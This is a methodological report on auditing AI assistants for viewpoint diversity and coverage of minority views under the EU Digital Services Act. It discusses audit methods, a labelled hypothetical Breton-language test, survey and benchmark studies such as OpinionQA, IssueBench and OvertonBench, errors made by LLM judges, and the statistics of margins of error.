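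The macro impact is the hardest part to establish. Meßmer and Degeling cite filter bubbles as a warning. Many people feared that recommenders were polarising societies by showing users only content they agreed with, but later research suggested that this fear was greatly exaggerated and that seeing opposing views may itself polarise people. Auditors who show that an assistant omits a view therefore can't assume that including it would make society less divided.

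### Ways to gather evidence

Meßmer and Degeling list several kinds of audit, all developed for platforms that display existing content. The last column of the table covers how each would work for an assistant.

| Audit | What the auditor does | Limits on a platform | For an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Inspects software, models and training data | Trade secrets; frequent changes; shows little about actual use | Nobody can read off from a model's parameters which views it will express |
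| Document | Reads policies, transparency reports or leaked files | Often incomplete, out of date or hard to compare | Published rules show what the company intends, not what the assistant does |
| Crowd-sourced | Collects data that users donate | Volunteers are rarely representative; privacy | Conversations can be more private than viewing histories |
| Sock-puppet | Programs accounts to imitate users | Rests on guesses about behaviour; usually breaks the terms of service | Each account needs a believable history of conversations |
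| Interface | Requests data through the company's programming interface (API) | The company decides what to share; results may differ from what users see | May lack the consumer app's instructions, memory or search |
| Scraping | Uses software to collect what a site displays | Misses personalisation; often breaks the terms of service | There is little to collect until the software asks a question |

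Audits can use sock puppets on a large scale. In one study that Meßmer and Degeling describe, researchers trained 100,000 YouTube accounts by having each watch 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum. YouTube's recommendations then led the accounts, especially the right-leaning ones, towards more biased and radical videos. Even with this many accounts, sock puppets may not behave as people do.

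Imitating the user of an assistant is harder still. Olaizola Rosenblat observes that people may reveal their job, health worries, location or politics during a single conversation, and that ChatGPT uses these details in its later answers. Switching off its memory of earlier conversations doesn't prevent this. The DSA requires a version of each recommender that does not profile users, but it's unclear what that would mean for a conversation. An auditor of viewpoints who asks a question from a new account sees only the default answer, and so also needs conversations in which the user has already mentioned, for example, being a farmer or a Muslim.

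Companies can run stronger tests on their own systems than outsiders can. When Twitter introduced its algorithmic timeline in 2016, it kept a control group of users on the old one. A later comparison found that the algorithm amplified mainstream right-wing posts more than mainstream left-wing ones, though it couldn't show why. OpenAI could look for suppression by comparing answers with and without a particular filter or training stage, and Article 34 gives it a reason to do so.

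### A worked scenario

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether ChatGPT serves Breton speakers who ask about the history of Brittany. France doesn't recognise Breton as an official language, so the DSA's language reporting would not cover Breton even on a platform. The details and numbers that follow are invented.

| Part | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Affected party | People who ask ChatGPT questions in Breton |
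| Characteristics | Pupils at Breton-language schools who are studying local history |
| Harm | Answers in Breton leave out important events and interpretations that answers in French include |
| Platform involvement | Training on little Breton text, and a search step that finds few Breton pages |
| Macro impact | Young speakers come to treat French as the only language for serious subjects |

The legal argument would rest on non-discrimination and on the duty to consider regional and linguistic aspects. The priority is harder to decide. Few people speak Breton and nearly all of them can switch to French, which suggests normal priority, but the decline of a language is hard to reverse. Ranking by the number of people affected will always put small languages last, so the auditor should disclose how much weight they gave that factor.

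A panel of historians and Breton speakers, chosen to include people who disagree, picks 40 topics. These might include the 1532 union with France, the revolt of 1675 and the punishment of children for speaking Breton at school. For each topic, the panel agrees on five claims that a good short answer should contain. Where historians disagree, for instance over how freely Brittany entered the union, a claim can be that the dispute exists. Native speakers write each question separately in Breton and French, so that neither version is a stiff translation of the other.

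The auditor asks each question ten times in each language, always from a new account in France, which gives 800 answers. People who read both languages then mark which claims each answer contains, since an LLM judge may be unreliable in Breton. Suppose the French answers contain 60% of the panel's claims on average and the Breton answers 36%, a gap of 24 percentage points.

The auditor then needs to know how much of the gap could be chance. Ten answers to one question are not ten independent pieces of evidence about Breton history, so the calculation treats each topic as one observation. If the gaps for the n topics have a standard deviation of s, the 95% confidence interval is

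average gap ± t × s / √n

where t is about 2 for 40 topics. If s is 15 points, the margin is 4.8 points and the interval runs from about 19 to 29.

Before collecting any answers, the panel should agree on what counts as a pass. It might set three conditions:

- The whole confidence interval for the gap lies below 10 points. If the whole interval lies above 10, the assistant fails, and if it includes 10, the auditor needs more topics.
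- The Breton answers contain at least half of the panel's claims on average. Without this condition, an assistant that knew nothing about Brittany in either language would pass.
- The Breton answers contain no more false statements than the French ones, within a margin set in advance. Otherwise an assistant could pass by adding guesses, some of which happened to be right.

In this example, the assistant fails the first two conditions. The number of topics matters as much as the threshold. With only ten topics, the margin would be 10.7 points, so even an assistant that showed no gap couldn't pass.

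To find the cause of a failed test, the auditor could ask, in both languages, about something unconnected with Brittany, such as Italian history. If the gap between the languages on these questions is 20 points, most of the problem is the assistant's weak command of Breton, and better coverage of Breton history would do little to fix it. If the gap is only 3 points, the problem is mainly how the assistant handles local history in Breton. Repeating the test without web search would show how much search contributes. These results would point to different measures under Article 35, such as training on more Breton text or searching French pages when someone asks in Breton.

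The test covers both the harm and the platform's part in it. Researchers would have to survey pupils over several years to find out whether they are turning away from Breton, and would still struggle to separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of school, family and television. The 10-point limit is also open to dispute, because the DSA gives no figure and Breton speakers might reasonably ask why they should accept any gap.

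### What independent audits are likely to check

Meßmer and Degeling predicted in 2023 that outside audit firms would mainly check whether companies had carried out and documented their risk assessments, rather than whether the assessments were valid. The law makes this likely because Article 37 requires an opinion on compliance, but Article 34 doesn't define how narrow an assistant's answers must be to count as a risk, or how much testing is enough. An audit firm could confirm that OpenAI had considered regional languages and written a report about them without testing ChatGPT in Breton. A firm may also leave out any part of the service it can't audit, as long as it explains why.

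The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) later set rules for how firms perform audits. It does not specify how much inequality to accept, so somebody else will have to make that judgement when setting a limit like the 10 points in the Breton example. A company that sets its own limit will probably choose one it can meet. Regulators would do better to publish a few worked scenarios with pass criteria, which firms could then apply to every assistant.

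*From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, examined how large platforms and Google Search handled risks to elections and public debate. It found no substantive development in their second set of risk reports, published in November 2025. Regulators were more positive in their first report on recurring risks, where they considered the platforms' management of those risks generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. The regulators relied on data from the platforms, which may explain part of the difference. Both reviews predate ChatGPT's designation.

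### What researchers can request

Vetted researchers may test things that audit firms don't. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, is using Article 40 to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. It wants to know whether they undermine media pluralism by taking visits away from news sites. Google Search is already subject to the DSA's strictest duties, so the researchers don't have to wait for the dispute over chatbots to end.

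Lorente and Gardhouse give some reason for concern, citing research in which Google users who saw an AI summary were about half as likely to click through to other websites as those who did not. But they also cite figures that put ChatGPT's referrals to news sites at 25 million between January and May 2025, compared with 1 million the year before. Neither figure shows which publishers gain or lose. If large national papers kept their readers while small regional ones lost theirs, the total could hide a serious loss of pluralism, and only the companies have the data to check.

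Traffic figures wouldn't show whether the summaries contain minority views. A researcher studying ChatGPT could ask OpenAI for data on which pages ChatGPT fetched, which it cited, and how often it searched and refused in each language. The researcher could also ask for answers from versions of the model before preference training, though OpenAI might object that this would expose trade secrets. If it did, it would have to propose another way to provide suitable data, and Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would have 15 days to decide.

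## How questions are put to assistants and how answers are coded

A diversity score is reliable if repeating the audit gives nearly the same result, and valid if it measures what the auditor says it measures. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, a model that always picked the first option on a list would get the same score every time, but the score would only reflect the order of the options. Reliability and validity both depend on how the auditor asks the questions and on who or what sorts the answers.

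### Opinion polls as a test

The first large audits of models' opinions used multiple-choice questions from surveys. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compiled OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls of Americans, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. They gave each question to nine models with lettered answer options and recorded the probability each model assigned to each letter as the next token. They left out the option to refuse and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to one, so they could compare each model's distribution of answers with the public's.

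Survey options often run in order, from "a great deal" to "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, W, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. With N options, the score for a question is

1 − W / (N − 1)

and the overall score is the average over all questions. Suppose the public divides 40/30/20/10 over four options. A model that puts everything on the second option scores 0.73, and one that puts everything on the fourth scores 0.33.

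A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.83, so random guessing can look fairly representative. This may help explain why OpenAI's base models matched the public better than its tuned ones in OpinionQA. One of the tuned models, text-davinci-003, usually put more than 99% on a single option. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Domínguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) used a different US survey and found that models favoured whichever answer was labelled A. Averaged over every order of the options, base models' answers were close to uniform.

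*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. Its similarity score was 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. The paper tested one Anthropic model, whose answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

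When the questions were translated into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers were not closest to those of people who speak these languages. Naming a country in the prompt did make the answers closest to those of its people, but could also produce a caricature. When told to answer as someone from Russia, the model gave a 74% probability to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, while about 31% of Russians had chosen that answer.

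### What forced choices do to the answers

Santurkar and colleagues called their data set a probe rather than a benchmark, and left open whether the results would carry over to ordinary conversations. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested this with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions with four answer options, none of them neutral. In ten of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, researchers had used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. Without such an instruction, four of ten models never gave a valid answer, and none of the others did so more than 76% of the time.

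In a sample of 100 invalid answers to a forced-choice test, 63 argued for both sides of the proposition. An assistant that practises Overton pluralism should answer this way, so the test discards some of the most relevant evidence.

Forced answers also depended on the wording. Across ten near-identical phrasings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 propositions, and its overall position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. The researchers then asked for texts such as blog posts, again telling the models to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral 7B on 23. No proposition moved the other way, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement. GPT-3.5's open-ended answers also varied with the phrasing, taking both sides of 13 propositions.

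Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems in five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked the models 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions, reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the options might therefore change an auditor's conclusion about which country a model resembles.

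In another test, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in 11 countries. When it had to choose, it favoured some countries over others, as an earlier study had reported. When they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time. The model may be impartial, or it may have learned to avoid such comparisons. Either way, an auditor who published only the forced answers would misrepresent its default behaviour.

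Khan and colleagues don't consider survey methods "fundamentally invalid", and other researchers still use them. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends fixed-choice tests as a consistent and manageable way to compare many models, and cites evidence that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. The Political Compass results partly support this, since GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten phrasings.

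Fixed choices also suit researchers who want to simulate a survey. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten models imitate respondents to four political surveys. Methods that restricted the models to the listed options matched the human data best overall. Survey questions can reveal a strong lean and allow direct comparison with people, but they can't show whether someone who asks an ordinary question will encounter a minority view.

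### Prompts from real conversations

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) bases its prompts on 1.77 million opening messages that people sent to chatbots, to get closer to ordinary use. The researchers identified 212 political issues in these messages and turned requests for writing help into 3,916 templates by replacing the subject with a blank. Annotators kept the original spelling but removed any slant, so a request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" with the subject left blank. The prompts are realistic in form but less opinionated than the original messages.

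The researchers inserted each issue into 1,000 templates and collected five answers to each prompt from each of eight models. Five answers are too few to assess a single prompt, but this gave 5,000 answers per issue for each model. A language model then labelled each answer as a refusal or on a five-point scale from wholly favourable to wholly unfavourable. GPT-4o mini took the same stance in at least half its answers on 180 issues, and on 111 of these the stance was not neutral. The eight models gave very similar answers, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence between any two of at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

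When told to write positively about an issue, GPT-4o mini often mentioned drawbacks, and on 77 issues most of its answers did so. IssueBench treats this hedging as a mild distortion, because the user didn't ask for the other side. An auditor looking for Overton pluralism would count it as presenting another view. The same labels can support either verdict, so auditors should first decide whether they are testing how well the assistant follows instructions or how wide a range of views it presents.

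### Personas and simulated users

IssueBench tests only the first answer, but people often ask follow-up questions and reveal things about themselves. Auditors can simulate these longer conversations with a fixed script or with a second language model that plays the user, much as sock-puppet accounts imitate the users of a platform.

A persona prompt assigns the assistant a role, for example "You are an elementary school teacher". It tests what the assistant can say in character, which may differ from what it tells a teacher who asks for advice.

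*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) used a factorial design to separate the effects of personas and follow-up questions. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions from real chats. The personas had five levels of detail, from none to a biography of about 150 words. Each level ran in all three settings: a single answer, an interview with neutral follow-ups such as "What other thoughts do you have on this topic?", and a discussion among five simulated people. Another model extracted the opinions from the answers, and Yao measured the average distance between the embeddings of these opinions.

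Naming an occupation produced most of the gain from personas. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location brought no consistent improvement and reduced variety in three models. Yao suggests that the extra details may trigger stereotypes. Raising the temperature or telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect.

Follow-up questions increased variety in every model, even without a persona. The interviews also produced largely different opinions from the discussions. On average, 79% of the groups of opinions found in one setting had no close match in the other, compared with about 30% when Yao split one set of answers at random.

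An audit that asks each question once, without a persona, will therefore understate the range of opinions a system can produce. The value of the extra opinions is less certain. Yao's main measure is average distance, which Su and colleagues advise against, although the number of distinct groups of opinions also rose by 13% to 61% from no persona to the full biography. Nobody checked the opinions against those of real people with the same backgrounds, and Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that personas can resemble outsiders' imitations of a group. A persona prompt is therefore closer to a measure of steerable pluralism than of what users see by default.

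### Agreement between human raters

Two people who read the same open-ended answer may code it differently. The simplest check is the share of answers on which they agree, but this can be high by chance when a view is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater had used each label the same number of times but assigned them at random. Suppose two raters look for a minority view in 100 answers. Each finds it in five, but only two of those answers are the same. They agree on 94 answers, so Pₒ is 0.94, but Pₑ is 0.905, so κ is only 0.37.

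Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters. In the Political Compass study, annotators reached a kappa of 0.93 when judging whether an answer agreed with a proposition, but 0.66 when judging whether an invalid answer argued for both sides, argued for one side, refused or did something else. Audits of minority views depend on this harder kind of judgement, though more than half of the study's disagreements were about what counted as a refusal.

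Raters can disagree even when they work carefully. A rater from a minority group may notice that an answer misstates the group's view when other raters don't. A majority verdict would hide such cases, so auditors should publish each rater's labels and describe who the raters were.

### Errors that LLM judges make

LLM judges should also be checked against human coding. IssueBench tested 13 models as judges on 500 answers that people had already coded, and the best reached a macro F1 score of 0.77. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the judge finds. "Macro" means that rare categories count as much as common ones.

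In most of its errors, the judge confused "only" with "mostly" favourable or unfavourable, and the score rose to 0.88 when the researchers merged these labels. The judge was better at telling support from opposition than at detecting a brief mention of the other side. In many answers, that mention may be the only appearance of a minority view.

Even small error rates can distort the figures for rare views. Suppose a view appears in 5% of answers, and a judge detects it in 80% of those but also reports it in 5% of the answers that lack it. The judge will report a rate of 8.75%. An auditor who has measured both error rates on a human-coded sample can correct for them:

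true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here, (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) gives the true 5%. But the auditor needs separate error rates for each assistant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they shared some of those models' mistakes, and underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong.

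*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that models from the same family often share training data and knowledge gaps. Using another company's judge may not solve this, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLMs and a different kind of judging model. Agreement between two judges is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

These studies tested judges on factual answers or on marking against set criteria. In an audit of viewpoints, the equivalent problem would arise if the assistant and the judge both lacked a school of thought, because the assistant would leave it out and the judge would mark the answer as complete. Any automated test of viewpoint coverage carries this risk, including the automated version of OvertonBench. A list of views compiled by people would reduce the risk.

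LLM judges are less dependable in languages with little training data. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers on multilingual judging. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, sometimes only English. Three used judges on low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba, without any such check. None covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

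*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) had models judge the same material in 25 languages and treated each language as a separate rater. The reported average Fleiss' kappa was only about 0.3, and consistency was worst in low-resource languages. A measured gap between an assistant's Welsh and English answers could therefore come from the judge. Better consistency alone wouldn't show that a judge is accurate, because it can make the same mistake in every language.

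### The developer interface and the consumer product

Many auditors send their questions through the API, which is cheaper and easier to automate, but most people use the consumer app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through both the API and the app to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They switched off memory and, where they could, web search, and submitted the two copies of each prompt within seconds of each other.

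Across nine benchmarks, API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than app answers. Repeated runs through the API agreed on whether an answer was correct 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in the apps. The API and app rankings of the seven systems had an average correlation of only 0.52. The researchers then added publicly circulated versions of the companies' standing instructions, which brought the API's consistency close to that of the apps but barely changed the gap in scores.

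The companies may run different versions of a model in their apps and APIs, and outsiders can't check whether they do. The benchmarks also mostly measured correctness, so the results don't show whether the apps present more or fewer views than the APIs. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) cites earlier, more relevant findings that ChatGPT and the API differed in which sources they chose and how varied those sources were.

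It can be hard to predict how a model's answers will differ between the API and the app. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compared seven models' answers to personality questionnaires and found less hostility through the API, although the apps might be expected to have stricter safety rules. Memory and web search could widen these differences in ordinary use. An audit that relies on the API should therefore repeat at least some of its questions in the app, both from a new account and from one with saved memories.

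Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that many updates happen silently, so a model can change while its name stays the same. If an auditor tested English in March and Welsh in May, an update in April could look like a difference between languages. Asking the questions in random order, with both languages mixed together, avoids this. Repeating a few fixed questions throughout the audit can help reveal an update.

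### Uncertainty about questions as well as answers

As in the Breton example, an auditor can't treat repeated answers to one question as independent evidence. With n questions and m answers to each, the 95% margin of error is

t × √(B/n + W/(nm))

B is the variance between questions, W is the average variance between answers to the same question, and t is about 2. Suppose a view appears in 30% of answers on average, and its rate varies between questions with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. B is then 0.0625 and W is 0.1475. The margin depends heavily on how the auditor divides 1,000 answers:

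| Design | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 questions, 50 answers each | ±12.0 points |
| 200 questions, 5 answers each | ±4.2 points |
| Either design, if the auditor wrongly treats all 1,000 answers as independent | ±2.8 points |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same problem in real benchmarks with groups of related questions, where allowing for the groups could more than triple the standard error. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that calculates such intervals. The calculation treats the questions as a random sample of those the auditor cares about, so the intervals can't correct for a biased choice of topics.

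*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual formulas for margins of error when there are fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommends Bayesian methods instead. The usual formulas fail most obviously when a view never appears. If a view is missing from 30 independent answers to one question, they give a rate of 0% with a margin of zero. Yet a view with a true rate of 9.5% would be missing from all 30 answers 5% of the time.

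### What an audit should report

Eight of the 12 earlier Political Compass studies didn't report settings such as temperature, and some didn't give their exact prompts, so nobody could repeat them precisely. At a minimum, an audit should report:

- whether it used the app or the API, the model's exact name and version, the type of account, the country, the dates, and whether memory and web search were on
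- every prompt in full, including instructions, personas and follow-ups, and how the auditor chose the questions
- the number of questions, of wordings for each question and of answers for each wording, with the temperature and other settings
- the coding rules, including how they treat refusals and answers that fit no category
- who the human raters were and which languages they read
- the name, version and prompt of any LLM judge, and its agreement with people for each assistant and each language
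- the baseline, the formula and a confidence interval that allows for variation between questions
- the answers themselves, because a company may withdraw the model, and other researchers could then recode its answers but not collect new ones

Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their plans before collecting data. Otherwise, an auditor could try several question formats and publish only the most striking result. To keep some questions secret for a repeat audit, an auditor could write twice as many as needed, divide them at random, and hold back half.

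## Whether minority viewpoints appear in answers

An answer may mention a minority view in a way that its holders find inadequate, so one way to test coverage is to ask them. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OvertonBench, a benchmark built on this principle.

### Asking the people who hold a view

The researchers recruited 1,208 English speakers in the United States, chosen to reflect the population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. They used 60 questions. Fifteen concerned political subjects such as tariffs and the death penalty, and 45 concerned values and everyday life, such as "Is piracy theft?" Each participant took three questions, so about 60 people considered each one. For each question, a participant:

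- wrote a short statement of their own view
- read answers from eight models and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each represented that view
- voted on at least ten statements from others, mostly fellow participants, by agreeing, disagreeing or staying neutral.

Software then grouped people who had voted alike, using a method adapted from Polis, a system for mapping opinion in online consultations. The number of groups varied with the question, and each group counted as one viewpoint. The groups seem to reflect real differences of opinion, since people agreed on average with 85% of the statements by members of their own group and 49% of those by people outside it.

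A view counts as covered if the people in its group rate the answer at least 4 ("mostly represented") on average. A model's OvertonScore is its average viewpoint coverage across all questions.

One question asked whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad gun rights. The software found six views. An answer that satisfies the 61% of participants who want stricter laws to reduce violence and the 5% who accept some regulation but also affirm gun rights covers two of the six views, so it scores 0.33. A weighted version adds the groups' shares instead, which gives 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini received these two scores. The other seven models' answers covered none of the six views.

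The weighted score penalises a model less for missing a rare view, so the unweighted score is more relevant to minority viewpoints. However, the unweighted score depends on a judgement about which views belong on the list.

### What the scores mean

Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' OvertonScores ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 to just over 0.41 for DeepSeek V3. Only Gemma 3 differed significantly from the average. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also measured the share of views covered by at least one of the eight models, which was 0.687. Nearly a third of the views were therefore missing from all eight answers, so the models' gaps overlap considerably.

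The models represented majority viewpoints poorly too. A model whose answers satisfied only the largest group on each question would have a weighted score of 0.524. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.530, and every other model scored lower. A low OvertonScore therefore isn't evidence that a model favours the majority over minorities.

Some of the "views" are also held by very few people. On gay conversion therapy, the software sorted about 60 people into 13 groups. According to the published coverage figures, two of those groups contained 82% of the participants, and the other 11 had one person each. In the unweighted score, each of those 11 people counts as much as the largest group. If one of them had rated an answer 3 instead of 4, the model's coverage on that question would have fallen by eight percentage points.

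A lone participant may hold a real minority view that a larger sample would have confirmed. Other lone participants may have voted carelessly or combined common opinions in an unusual way. An answer would have to satisfy all of them to score 1, which is probably impossible on many questions. The gap between 0.39 and 1 therefore exaggerates how much of the public debate is missing. The researchers didn't test a human-written answer meant to cover every view, so it's hard to know what a good score would be.

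The ranking of models depends on the subject. On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest score (0.358) and DeepSeek V3 the lowest (0.219). On the questions about values, DeepSeek V3 had the highest score (0.492) and o4-mini was significantly below average (0.395). Poole-Dayan and colleagues ranked o4-mini first in an earlier version with 100 participants and 30 questions. The threshold mattered less, since the top three models stayed the same when the researchers lowered it from 4 to 3.6.

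A score also doesn't show which views are missing. Two models could both score 0.4 even if one omits religious arguments and the other omits economic ones. Peter and colleagues criticise research on Overton pluralism for not discussing which topics models leave out, or what the consequences are.

### Replacing the raters with a model

Recruiting 1,208 people for every new model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tried an automated version on the political questions. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written statement and ratings of other models' answers, and asked it to predict the participant's rating of one more answer. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 error from averaging the participant's other seven ratings.

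The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated scores, but this is weak evidence that they agree. The researchers replaced human ratings with automated ones for only one model at a time and kept the human ratings of the other seven, so the two rankings would be similar almost regardless of the replaced model's score. If that model landed in a random position, the correlation would still average 0.84.

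The predicted scores in the paper allow a stricter comparison:

| Model | Score from human ratings | Rank | Score from predictions | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 1 | 0.299 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 2 | 0.262 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.289 | 3 | 0.226 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.282 | 4 | 0.292 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 5 | 0.197 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 6 | 0.254 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 7 | 0.329 | 1 |
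| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 8 | 0.224 | 7 |

The rank correlation between these two columns of scores is only about 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranks seventh on the human scores and first on the automated ones. The human scores are close together, so small errors can change the order, but a developer choosing between models needs the order to be right.

The researchers used the automated version to score three newer models on the political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.188. Newer releases have since overtaken all three, and the weak agreement in the table makes even the large gap between Gemini and the others uncertain.

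### Why a neutral answer can leave views out

The 15 political questions came from Model Slant, a data set for which Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked people to compare pairs of answers and judge whether they favoured Democrats or Republicans. A slant score near zero means that readers saw little bias towards either party. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared neutrality with coverage for the seven models that appear in both OvertonBench and Model Slant. The correlation was −0.41, meaning that models that covered more views tended to seem less neutral.

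In the voting-age example, an assistant might answer that the voting age involves a balance between maturity and participation, and that people disagree about it. Few readers would call this biased, but people who hold any of the five positions would not find their reasons in it. Another assistant might explain all five positions. Three of them would lower the voting age for at least some people or elections, so a reader looking for party bias could see the answer as slanted towards change.

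The correlation could also have arisen because some participants gave high ratings to answers that agreed with them. They were rating how well an answer represented their perspective, but the ratings don't separate feeling represented from feeling supported. An answer that sided with a large group could therefore gain coverage and also look slanted.

Seven models are also too few to establish a relationship. With a correlation of −0.41, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. Only a correlation beyond about ±0.75 would be statistically significant. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) nonetheless treats the result as proof that pluralism can't be reduced to safe, centrist answers. That conclusion is right, but the voting-age example supports it better than the correlation does. Neutrality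 and coverage are different properties, and nobody yet knows how often a model has to give up one to get the other.

### Paired prompts and third positions

AI companies have concentrated on neutrality. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a study of political bias in late 2025. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* notes that the studies came out within a few weeks of each other and that both were intended to show that the companies' models were not ideologically biased.

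Paired prompts are one way to test even-handedness. The tester asks for the same piece of work from two opposing sides, such as an essay in favour of lowering the voting age to 16 and an essay in favour of keeping it at 18, and people or an LLM judge compare the results. If the assistant writes one essay with enthusiasm but fills the other with warnings or refuses to write it, it is treating the two sides unequally. A questionnaire would miss this, because an assistant can choose "no opinion" on every item and still give one side better help.

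Because the user names the position in paired prompts, they mainly test steerable pluralism and don't show which views an assistant presents by default. An assistant could pass by refusing both requests or writing two equally poor essays, so the tester has to score refusals and quality separately.

The method is weakest when a question has more than two positions. Five views on the voting age make ten possible pairs, so a test that uses one pair leaves nine unchecked. An assistant could treat the two best-known views equally and leave out the other three, such as the proposal to give votes at 16 to people who pay income tax. It would then score 100% for even-handedness but at most 40% for viewpoint coverage. The political questions in OvertonBench had an average of 9.6 opinion groups each, so two positions will often be too few, even allowing for groups of one person. A tester could reduce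 the problem by listing the positions first and drawing pairs from the whole list.

Newer models still differ greatly in whether they present even two sides. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both political perspectives in 93%. Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, also leaned left more often than not, although their makers present them as conservative alternatives.

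Gemini 3 Pro, the previous version of the most two-sided model in that test, had the lowest predicted coverage in OvertonBench. The two results don't really conflict, because the model versions and scoring methods differ and the prediction may be wrong. They are also what to expect from a model that reliably summarises the left and right positions but no others.

### Where the list of views comes from

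An audit that doesn't check answers against a list of views can reach a much more favourable verdict. In *An AI-Powered Audit*, Democracy Reporting International tested older versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, along with the small model Falcon 7B. It asked them contentious political, social and economic questions in English, Colombian Spanish and Serbian. Language models scored the answers for pluralism, using a definition based on human rights, and people reviewed the results.

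Several models scored high without any special prompting. They did worst on the role of the state, especially its use of force and its involvement in the economy, and better on gender. Scores didn't differ significantly among the three languages, though Serbian had the highest average.

These results are hard to reconcile with the OvertonScores, but the two audits measured different things. An LLM judge can detect that an answer contains several perspectives but can't easily identify which ones are missing, while people who hold a missing view notice immediately. Democracy Reporting International acknowledges that its human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the automated scores on how diverse an answer was.

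*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) uses opinions from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal disputes in which people ask whether they have behaved badly. Its method, PluralEval, splits the comments into single opinions, groups similar ones and summarises each group. An LLM judge then checks whether a model's answers express the opinion in each summary.

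Reddit users volunteer their opinions, so PluralEval's list may include arguments that survey designers would not have thought of. But the people who hold these views don't rate the answers, so PluralEval can count a view as present even when its supporters would say the answer distorts it. OvertonBench is designed to catch this mistake.

The judge's errors make this more likely. In a check of 100 pairs, it agreed with human raters 80% of the time, and it mostly erred by accepting a related but different opinion as a match. Mundada and colleagues reply that this leniency affects all models, so comparisons between them still hold. That is less reassuring for minority views, because many are unusual versions of a common position. A lenient judge might count the taxpayer proposal as covered whenever an answer supports voting at 16.

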